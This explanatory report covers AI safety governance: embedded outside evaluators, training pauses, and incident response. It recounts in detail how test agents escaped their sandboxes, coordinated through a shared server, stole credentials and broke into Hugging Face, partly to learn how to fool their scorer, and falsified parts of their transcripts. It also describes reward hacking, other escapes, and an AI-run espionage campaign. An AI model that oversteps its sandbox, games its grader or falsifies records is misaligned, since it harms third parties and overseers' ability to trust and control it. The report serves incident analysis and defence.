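One response to unreliable scores is to let outsiders see how the developer produced them. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can remove information in narrow categories, but METR may publicly criticise these redactions. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside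 evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives these details and describes two lower tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), the company wants evaluators to have enough expertise to notice when a test has failed, financial and operational independence, sufficient access, and freedom to publish. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic chose METR, whereas a bank can't choose its examiners.

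OpenAI then reached agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that these organisations may see checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the assessment. An evaluator with access to old checkpoints could establish when a model first acquired a dangerous ability, which OpenAI left out of its announcements about Astra.

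Critics think these terms are too weak. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to match Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of this promise. Apollo, for example, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI will also choose which staff Apollo can speak to, and Transluce can meet only researchers OpenAI has approved in advance.

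An earlier METR investigation, separate from the embedded team's work, shows what investigators can learn from such access. From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied how fast Anthropic was improving its models. It found that scores on Anthropic's own index of benchmarks had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 shortly before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher because it included unreleased models. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's research, though it was very uncertain about this number.

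Ajeya Cotra of METR read the report alongside Anthropic's safety policy and thought the company had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration", according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic had not yet published its own assessment.

However, outsiders can't check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the evidence was commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. This is a fair concern, since a detailed account of a dangerous ability can help people reproduce it. A joint laboratory would face the same problem with its member states, because some would have national programmes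 that could use the information.

### The measures of 30 November 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI each announced a further measure on 30 November. Anthropic said that for 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research to make future models more capable. During that period, it may still use the model for safety tests and alignment research once it judges internal use to be safe, according to Revista E&N's *Anthropic pone un límite al uso de IA*.

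The wait gives evaluators some time before a new model can speed up work on its successor. If a full set of tests takes 10 days, four days remain to act on the results, which is enough to order a halt but probably not to build new safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommended 60 to 90 days in the same announcement, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. He wants the law to require the longer wait for models that are a large advance.

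The difference is substantial at Anthropic's current pace. The company finished training three unreleased models in July, August to September, and September to October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. With a 90-day wait, it would often have trained a newer model before it could use the last one for this research, while a 14-day wait would still let it use each model to help build the next for much of that model's time at the frontier.

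Anthropic also postponed the first and largest phase of training for its next model from November to January, to improve its security and safeguards. It said no incident had prompted the delay. In the meantime, it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. A joint laboratory might do such work more easily in a planned pause than during an emergency.

OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and prove their safeguards are adequate before crossing each one. The limits could rise as safety methods improved. The company wants the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what a model does. OpenAI reported that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, so such a rule might have affected a model it had already released.

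To measure progress, OpenAI suggests perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means, roughly, that the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely options, so a lower score is better. Calculating perplexity takes little compute, so a developer can do it for every checkpoint. But it does not show whether a model can hack a bank, and it misses gains from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged these limits and the difficulty of comparing perplexity between companies. Perplexity might be useful for deciding when to run the dangerous-capability evaluations, but it can't replace them.

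Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. Amodei wants public agencies or licensed third parties to test models and to have the power to block their training or release.

### Whether developers can grade themselves

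In the Astra case, OpenAI wrote the threshold, designed most of the tests, interpreted the results and decided that its safeguards were good enough for release. The obvious objection is that a company with a product to sell will be lenient with itself.

OpenAI assessed Astra's abilities strictly, raising the alarm before it had proof and accepting delays. Its staff also knew the model better than any outsider and could test it during training. The warning about the model's extraordinary power may also have been good advertising, but the pauses were expensive, and the company could have advertised without them.

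The decision to release Astra is harder to defend against the objection, because OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk and the company's leaders decide what is sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from 2025, argues that the framework does not specify how sure the company must be that its safeguards work. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, go further and argue that it does not commit the company to any particular practice. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in the company's own set of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got past Astra, although OpenAI has other safeguards behind the model. The framework gives outsiders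 no way to tell whether that is sufficient.

A company can also change its rules. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define the next level of danger, including tests for warning signs, before it trained a model at the level below. When it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, its policy had general thresholds for the next level but not the detailed tests for warning signs, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic replied that it had replaced the 2023 policy and published the changes.

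Embedded evaluators reduce the problem but don't remove it, because companies still select them and may not invite back one that is too harsh. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a legal remedy proposed by Anthropic, in which an independent system would rate evaluators and assign them to companies so that developers couldn't shop around for a lenient one. This seems the most promising fix, but it depends on institutions that hardly exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviewed OpenAI's own proposals for regulation and found that the measurement methods, threshold definitions and assessment bodies were mostly still to be built.

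The member states of a joint laboratory would have paid billions for results and might be as reluctant to stop as a company with shareholders. They could have a body independent of the laboratory's management appoint the evaluators, and give the evaluators the right to report a bad result directly to every member. The founders would have to agree to this before the first dangerous result, because afterwards at least one of them would probably have a reason to object.

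## The break-in at Hugging Face and other agents that left their tests

Testing a model for dangerous abilities is dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with some safeguards switched off when its agents left their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking someone without authorisation.

The record is detailed enough to follow much of the incident hour by hour. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August with a table of events timed to the minute. Hugging Face published its own timeline, and three outside researchers had access to more than a thousand transcripts of the agents' work. All times below are in UTC.

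### Two months of warnings

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. The agents taking it had no direct internet connection, but they could fetch software packages from Artifactory, a server inside OpenAI's research network shared by agents in many separate sandboxes.

Agents began to misuse the server long before July. On 12 May an agent in training needed a protein database file that it could not reach, so it left a note on the server asking someone to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, which turned the server into a message board. On 26 May agents used the server to reach the internet. One of OpenAI's teams noticed the message board and some of the forbidden internet access around that time, but agents were still making outside connections through the server in June.

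On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator rights over the server. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day, and responders traced the activity to the test. They saw that agents were using the server as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

The agents carried on for another week, until their traffic overloaded the server late on 4 July. During the repair, staff found that someone had taken control of it. They took the server offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and brought a rebuilt server online at 01:16 on 6 July. They also reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory. But the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or understand its significance, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

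Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of them could have triggered an earlier response. The clearest missed chance was probably on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, when responders already had the essential facts. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that they lacked the authority to stop the run. Hastings-Woodhouse would give every technical employee the right to halt work, but that right doesn't help if employees see no need to use it. A rule set in advance might have worked better, for example that a run must stop whenever its agents communicate outside their sandboxes and may restart only once someone has explained how they did it.

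### The attack

The rebuilt server had other flaws, and agents were back on the internet within about a day of the restart. The table combines OpenAI's times with two from Hugging Face's timeline (22:43 on 11 July and 14:14 on 13 July), as reported in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet through the rebuilt server |
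| 8 July, 16:01 | An agent starts a new message board |
| 9 July, 08:30 | Agents run commands in a customer's workspace at Modal, a cloud company |
| 10 July, 09:41 | An agent finds 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and shares them |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server gives agents some of its internal secrets |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents run their first command on a Hugging Face server |
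| 11 July, 22:43 | A stolen credential gives them administrator access to several groups of servers |
| 12 July, 17:28 | Agents copy a private 731 MB dataset into OpenAI's research environment |
| 13 July, 00:50 | Agents download private source code |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Hugging Face records the last action, after its staff have cut network access |

The agents went from their first command to administrator access in about six and a half hours. Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 actions over four and a half days, 44% of them on 11 July. Its records don't fully match OpenAI's. For example, Hugging Face dates the agents' first commands in the Modal workspace to 04:01 on 9 July, more than four hours before OpenAI's first entry for it.

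Hugging Face confirmed that the agents had opened five datasets with solutions to ExploitGym and a similar test, CyberGym. OpenAI says the agents also downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no changes to the models and software it publishes.

### What the outside investigators found

Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack, more than 90% joined it quickly.

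The agents also divided the work. One sent out hundreds of assignments, and others ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks but gave the group useful information. This makes containment harder, because stopping one agent achieves little if the rest can read its notes.

The break-in seems to have started with impossible tasks. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had solved, according to OpenAI. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, 93% were among these 198. Before the attack, many agents had concluded that their tasks had no legitimate solution. OpenAI says that the agents were looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent had not been trying to break things and had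 behaved somewhat cautiously.

A laboratory designing a test can keep the answers out of reach, but an agent trying to fool a scorer also has a reason to tamper with the record of its own actions. Wijk and colleagues found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Even so, investigators would be wise to rely on records that agents can't reach.

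The outside investigation mostly covered 7 to 13 July and left out the earlier warnings, OpenAI's own investigation and its repairs. OpenAI could remove any non-public information, although the investigators wrote that, apart from the redactions they mention, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They did not examine why OpenAI took so long to notice, which is the most important question for emergency planning. According to The Decoder, METR has since called for investigations, which could take weeks or months, into the root causes of such incidents.

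### How two companies found the same incident

Hugging Face noticed the break-in through an AI system that sorts its security alerts. According to noze, several of the company's defences had raised alerts during the attack, but the system rated them too low, so nobody connected them in time. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI system had attacked the company and that the company had told law enforcement. Hugging Face did not know whose system it was.

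When Hugging Face investigated the break-in, its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on its own machines. A joint laboratory should probably choose and test a model for analysing attacks before it needs one.

OpenAI got in touch on 17 July, but as a customer worried about whether the attackers had reached its data. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out the irony.

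Two days later, at 12:03 on 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research network. Agents were again attacking the systems around their test, and some regained administrator rights over the package server by using material that earlier agents had left there. At 14:43 agents began reading 956 passwords and other secrets, including some that belonged to the monitoring tool. By 15:59 they controlled a machine that their sandbox ran on. At 17:34 an agent solved its assigned task in the intended way. Responders began to stop the runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes after the alert.

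Even if the alert had taken 30 minutes to arrive, OpenAI's new 30-minute rule would have required staff to pause the runs by 13:03, well before the agents read the secrets.

On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files they had saved from an outside account the agents had used for storage. They asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's package server during its investigation. OpenAI announced its role the next day. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company blamed a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one.

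### The steps of containment

OpenAI first stopped the active ExploitGym runs, then blocked new ones on 20 July. It is now building a tool that can halt all runs of a given kind at once, which would have helped on 19 July.

Staff then removed what the agents had built. In the first hours of 20 July, they shut down six groups of programs, deleted 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 folders that agents had used for messages. They also began to rebuild the affected servers. According to SANS's *SEC536*, Hugging Face went further and rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure because it could not tell leftover test code from real hacking tools.

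Staff have to copy the evidence before this cleaning. OpenAI preserved the files in the outside account before it removed them from public view, and those files led it to Hugging Face. If OpenAI had deleted them to limit the damage, it might have needed much longer to find the victim.

OpenAI also cut network access on 20 July, at first blocking all outgoing connections from the research environment. In a future incident, staff should probably cut network access at the same time as they first stop agents, because this also restricts any agents they have missed.

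OpenAI revoked credentials on 5 July, but on 13 July agents stole the means to make new ones, and on 19 July other agents found the stolen material and used it. Staff therefore have to replace every secret the agents could have read, not only the passwords they used, and then search for copies the agents may have hidden.

The model that had led the attack took longest to contain. By 23 July OpenAI's teams reported that they had shut down all work with the model's family and locked away the weights. Two days later the company stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives. On 29 July, ten days after the first stop, it found one more checkpoint from the family still running. A laboratory needs an up-to-date list of every copy to avoid this.

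OpenAI warned Hugging Face on the day it found the credentials, and told JFrog about further flaws in JFrog's software. It then reviewed its models' past activity to find other victims. By late October it had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Victims should be told as soon as there is good evidence that an attack has affected them, because they can't start replacing their own credentials until they know.

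### Which safeguards failed

The sandboxes were separate, but many agents used the same package server. They could leave each other messages there without exploiting any flaw. Flaws in the server's software then gave them a route to the internet. OpenAI now requires separate layers of isolation for its riskiest work, so that a single failure isn't enough to let an agent escape.

Training had made the problem worse. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results. When OpenAI's staff reviewed old training runs, they found that agents had sometimes earned rewards by cheating. One agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software found the original and copied it. During one training run, agents tried to probe the surrounding systems more and more often. OpenAI could have seen this earlier, but it had monitored models' reasoning mainly when staff used coding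 agents, and less during training and tests.

The agents also lacked the safeguards that customers' versions have. In later experiments, the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products made attacks on surrounding systems more than 100 times rarer. Testers have to leave out some of these safeguards and rely more on the sandbox and the monitors.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, since the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. However, OpenAI revised the monitoring after the incident, so it is judging the system on a case it already knew about. A later model may also write less openly, as Astra does. On 27 June, the alert arrived in time, but the staff let the run continue.

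### Other agents that broke out

Agents also broke into three other organizations. Anthropic found these break-ins when it re-examined its own tests, and disclosed them on 30 July. The earliest was in April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) attributes them to Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, in tests that people had set up wrongly. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

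The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, saw similar behaviour. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in the institute's cyber tests, most of them by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. They included attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. The institute recorded unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. If that rate held and runs were independent, 50 runs would have a 99% chance of including at least one with an unsanctioned action. A laboratory that tests hacking ability should therefore expect agents to overstep their limits and have staff on duty who can respond.

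Meta has also described agents escaping their sandboxes in internal tests, according to the same Axios report. Google confirmed in September that it had a similar case in May.

In one earlier case, OpenAI itself noticed the problem. An internal model built to work alone for very long periods had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture, but it also behaved in unwanted ways that the company's tests had missed. Only a few people were using it, under monitoring. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the unwanted behavior, improved the model and its safeguards, and then restored access, still under monitoring.

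### The pauses and the restarts

OpenAI announced its two-week training pause on 18 August. Fortune reports that this was the first time the company had paused any development over safety concerns. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. The 30-minute rule became one of the conditions for further work. It covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

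Anthropic, by contrast, said in mid-August that a pause on its most capable models was unnecessary if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But by the end of the month it had disclosed a pause of several weeks in some of its riskier training.

OpenAI's new rules did not prevent another escape. On 20 September a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company stopped the run and paused reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models. It resumed both on 1 October, after an 11-day pause, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports.

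Before the restart, OpenAI moved its training and tests into offline environments and had teams of its own agents try to break out, as it describes in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services, and some escaped their sandboxes and reached the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened the network and improved its tools for monitoring and shutdown. It concluded that an agent could not "trivially exploit" any route to the internet without its monitors detecting it.

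This was a far more thorough restart than the one on 7 July, when OpenAI repaired the known flaw and agents escaped again within about a day. But a difficult route could remain even if agents could not "trivially" escape. If 10,000 escape attempts all failed, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its July experiments, and at that rate about nine of 30,000 agents would escape if each tried once. Most agents would never try, but one escaped agent could be enough if it found a way to tell the others.

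OpenAI also judged for itself whether it had met its conditions. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported several new weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI told the two groups that it had since patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. In a joint laboratory, outside evaluators could check the repairs before a restart. This would probably lengthen the pause by some days, but a failed restart would do more harm.

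### Why others so often noticed first

The table gives the three intervals for the cases with usable dates. An alarm that staff misjudge doesn't count as detection.

| Case | Occurrence to detection | Detection to containment | Detection to notification |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents reach the internet, 26 May | Very short, by one team | About 40 days, and then only briefly | About ten weeks, to the public |
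| Agents take over the package server, 26 June | 9 days, though an alarm came after one | Hours | 1 day, to JFrog |
| Break-in at Hugging Face, as Hugging Face saw it | Less than 58 hours, including containment | Included in the first interval | About 3 days, to the public |
| Break-in at Hugging Face, as OpenAI saw it | About 9 days | Hugging Face had already ended it | Same day to Hugging Face, 1 day to the public |
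| Intrusion into OpenAI's own network, 19 July | Within hours | Staff began stopping runs 5½ hours after the alarm | By early August, to the public |
| Anthropic's earliest case, April | About 3 months | Unclear | Probably 2 weeks or less, to the public |
| Google, May | Unclear | Unclear | 3 to 5 months from occurrence to public confirmation |
| OpenAI's escape of 20 September | Apparently the same day | Apparently the same day | 5 days or less, to the public |

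OpenAI's own staff and tools detected signs of trouble in most of its cases. In May, June and July, nobody with the right responsibilities understood what the signs meant. One team knew about the message board in May and the responders knew in June, but the leaders in charge of incidents did not know in July. OpenAI notes that such behaviour doesn't fit neatly into the usual categories of safety or security. It now plans to name the teams that must take part in a response and the people who may order a pause.

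A hacking test also produces many false alarms, because the agents are supposed to hack. Strange activity on Hugging Face's servers had no such innocent explanation. If one run in 500 escaped and always set off an alarm, but 20% of ordinary runs set off the same alarm, only about 1% of alarms would mean an escape, and the staff would soon learn to ignore them. A better alarm watches something an agent has no legitimate reason to touch, such as a fake password in a part of the network outside the test. If every escape but only one ordinary run in 10,000 set it off, about 95% of its alarms would be real. OpenAI is adding traps of this kind.

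Timing may also have played a part. The alarm of 27 June, the discovery of 5 July, the worst of the attack, the alarm of 19 July and the escape in September all fell on weekends. This could be a coincidence, but agents keep working at weekends, when most staff don't. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes on any day.

Later reviews find more escapes because the reviewers know what to look for. Anthropic and OpenAI kept records of their tests but searched them for escapes only after the Hugging Face case had shown what one looked like. The published cases are also not a fair sample, because a laboratory that quickly stops an agent has less to announce than one whose agents have broken into another company. Outsiders are probably the first to notice less often than these cases suggest.

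A joint laboratory could still shorten the delay with a rule. Whenever anyone reports an attack by unidentified AI agents, the laboratory searches its own logs that day and asks the victim for technical details to compare. Hugging Face published such a report on 16 July and suspected that the attacker's software came from security research. If OpenAI had compared records with Hugging Face then, it might have found the connection three days before agents read the 956 secrets in its own network.

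## Detecting misuse, from the 2025 espionage campaign to insiders

In misuse, a model does roughly what a person asks, so staff have to recognise that the person's purpose is harmful. This differs from the Hugging Face break-in, which nobody had asked the agents to carry out. The best-known case of misuse is an espionage campaign that Anthropic discovered in September 2025. Those attackers were outside customers, but a joint laboratory would also have to watch for misuse by its own employees and the states that own it.

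### The espionage campaign of September 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions. Some coverage did not clearly distinguish the organisations targeted from those breached. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, for example, opens by describing a breach of at least 30 organisations.

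A person chose each target, and AI agents then looked for weaknesses, broke in and sorted what they found. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work. In another, extracting a database took the agents two to six hours and the operator five to twenty minutes. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80–90% of the work and that people had to step in at perhaps four to six decision points per campaign. The model also invented results, such as passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its output.

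Anthropic's full report applies the 80–90% figure to tactical work, which presumably excludes building the software that coordinated the agents. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that people built that software and that it was the hardest part. He thought the campaign would have needed a team of about ten without AI.

Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, explained the detection to Congress in December 2025 (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). Anthropic uses several automated systems to find suspicious activity, including classifiers, which are models that score activity for signs of hacking, and YARA rules, which are patterns that match known malicious code. One of these systems raised an alarm, and people began investigating immediately. Graham did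 not say which system it was, though Anthropic says it detected the attack because the activity was sustained.

The alarm came within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity. Graham said it took that long because the group hid where its traffic came from, pretended to be testing defences, and spread the work over many accounts so that each piece looked harmless.

The investigation took ten days. Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, told affected organisations "as appropriate", and informed the authorities and industry partners. It also shared technical traces of the attack with other AI developers. The public learned of the campaign on 13 November, about two months after its discovery. Anthropic did not name the authorities. When a congressman asked Graham which part of the Department of Homeland Security to thank for working with the company, Graham offered to follow up.

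Detection therefore took up to 14 days and containment up to another ten. The two stages in Anthropic's examples together take the model at most about ten hours, so the attackers had plenty of time to complete intrusions before anyone noticed.

### What outside experts doubted

Many security researchers complained that they could do little with the report. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, noted that it contained no indicators of compromise, traces such as network addresses that defenders can search for in their own records. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* called it "90% Flex 10% Value". Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with organisations that had information-sharing agreements with it. This protects the company's methods, but a hospital or small manufacturer without such an agreement doesn't receive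 the indicators.

Beaumont also objected that the techniques were all standard. Anthropic doesn't dispute this, since its claim is about speed and labour, but outsiders can't check that claim either. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, asked which tasks AI had really accelerated and how often people had to intervene. In TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group doubts that attackers could get models to cooperate in ways that nobody else can. Anthropic weakened its case by first reporting thousands of requests per second, which it corrected a day later to thousands of requests in total at the peak, often several per second.

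The attribution to China also depends mostly on Anthropic's own account. Independent agencies had not confirmed it when Fox Business published *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations*. Klein cited similarities to earlier Chinese operations, the choice of targets, and a working day from nine to six with weekends off, along with evidence he could not disclose. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would use an American model when it was likely to be caught doing so, and suggested that the group wanted to be seen.

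A company can publish an accusation like this and leave readers to judge it, but a joint laboratory that accused one of its own members would need evidence it could show to all the others. Showing that the activity matched that member's office hours would not be enough.

Later cases make it less likely that GTG-1002 was a one-off. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, reports that the same methods have spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals, though this is again Anthropic's own evidence. In one case, criminals went from a single stolen access token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A laboratory that takes two weeks to notice such an attack is too late to prevent it and can only help with the cleanup.

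### From an alarm to a suspended account

Automated systems screen sessions first because no staff could read everything users do. Their main difficulty is that misuse is rare. Suppose ten in a million sessions are misuse, and a detector catches 90% of the misuse and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless sessions. It would raise nine true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. Automatically banning everyone it flagged would punish about 110 innocent users for each guilty one.

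Human review improves this a great deal. Suppose a reviewer recognises 90% of the real cases and correctly clears 99% of the harmless ones. If a second reviewer then checks whatever is left, with the same accuracy and independently of the first, nearly all the remaining cases are real:

| Stage | Misuse remaining | Harmless sessions remaining | Share that is misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 10 | 999,990 | 0.001% |
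| After the automatic detector | 9 | about 1,000 | 0.9% |
| After one reviewer | 8.1 | about 10 | 45% |
| After two reviewers | 7.3 | about 0.1 | 99% |

Each stage also misses some real cases. The detector alone misses one of the ten, while the whole chain misses almost three. A laboratory can limit the damage by matching its response to the stage. For example, it might restrict a session's tools after the first review, when about half of the remaining flags are correct, and close the account after the second. At ten minutes per alarm, the first review takes about 170 hours, or 21 working days for one person. If the laboratory handles a million sessions a day, it needs at least 21 reviewers each day, however it arranges their shifts.

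Investigators then look for other accounts that belong to the same operation, which is the best defense against attackers who divide their work into harmless-looking pieces. If the detector flags only 5% of such pieces, an operation of ten pieces has a 40% chance of triggering at least one alarm, and an operation of 100 has a 99% chance. The flagged piece will still look harmless alone, so the reviewer needs to see what related accounts are doing. Shared payment details, software or targets can connect the accounts, but a careless investigator could also connect two strangers who use the same university network.

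Closing the first account warns the attackers, who may open new ones. Waiting reveals more of the operation but gives them time to steal more. Anthropic closed accounts during its investigation, which seems right when there are victims. A laboratory could reasonably wait longer if the users were still only planning.

The developer may know more about the damage than the victims do. In the 2025 campaign, Claude kept detailed notes for its operators, including lists of the credentials it had collected. A useful notice to a victim would list the systems the attackers entered, when they entered them, and which passwords to replace. The developer may also have to notify people other than the immediate victim. According to Anthropic, a 2026 breach at a software company exposed data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

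The same criminals stole a victim's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack others. Their requests would have appeared to come from a legitimate customer. In such a case the laboratory has to disable the key and tell its owner.

### When the user has a right to be there

An insider at an AI laboratory could have every permission needed to do harm. US investigators concluded that the 2001 anthrax letters came from a government scientist who worked with the bacteria lawfully. The AI laboratory would at least know its insiders' names, usual work and supervisors, which Anthropic did not know about GTG-1002.

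However, false alarms about insiders do more harm. Suppose a laboratory has 3,000 staff and visiting researchers, one of whom is misusing a model. Each month it checks everyone's activity with a detector that wrongly flags 1% of innocent people. It will have about 360 false alarms a year. Each one casts suspicion on a colleague, who may be a foreign government's employee. The first review should therefore be confidential, and an alarm should not count against anyone the reviewers clear.

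Misuse by a member state is harder to define. GTG-1002 falsely claimed to be testing defences, but a member's cyber agency might make the same claim truthfully and later use the results for an attack. Reviewers can't tell from the agency's requests what it intends, but they could require each hacking project to register its purpose and the systems it will test, with written consent from their owners. The laboratory could then stop the agency's agents if they scan a power company that isn't registered, without first proving what the agency intended.

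An office that no single member controls should run the investigation, and nationals of the suspected state should not take part. The office would also need the authority to warn the target without a vote. The first warning could describe the technical danger without naming the suspect, because the target needs to fix the vulnerability that day but can wait for a reliable attribution. At the same time, the laboratory could suspend the project's access without suspending the state's membership.

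None of this would work well against the host state, which could send police into the data centre. The other members would have to rely on technical protection of the weights, copies of the records held abroad, and the political damage the host would suffer if it were caught.

### Controls on people with access

Two-person authorisation requires two people to separately approve a dangerous action, such as copying weights or switching off a safeguard. It works best when someone else chooses the pair. Suppose a foreign service has recruited ten of a laboratory's 1,000 authorised staff. If a roster assigns two people at random, the chance that both work for that service is about one in 11,000. But if the first person can choose the second, a recruit can simply pick another recruit. A joint laboratory can also require the two to come from different member states. Even then, the second person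 needs time to read the request so that approval doesn't become a habit.

Actions that make the laboratory safer should not need two people's approval. Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal lets one employee halt a training run. If this required a second signature, a saboteur could block the halt by being unavailable.

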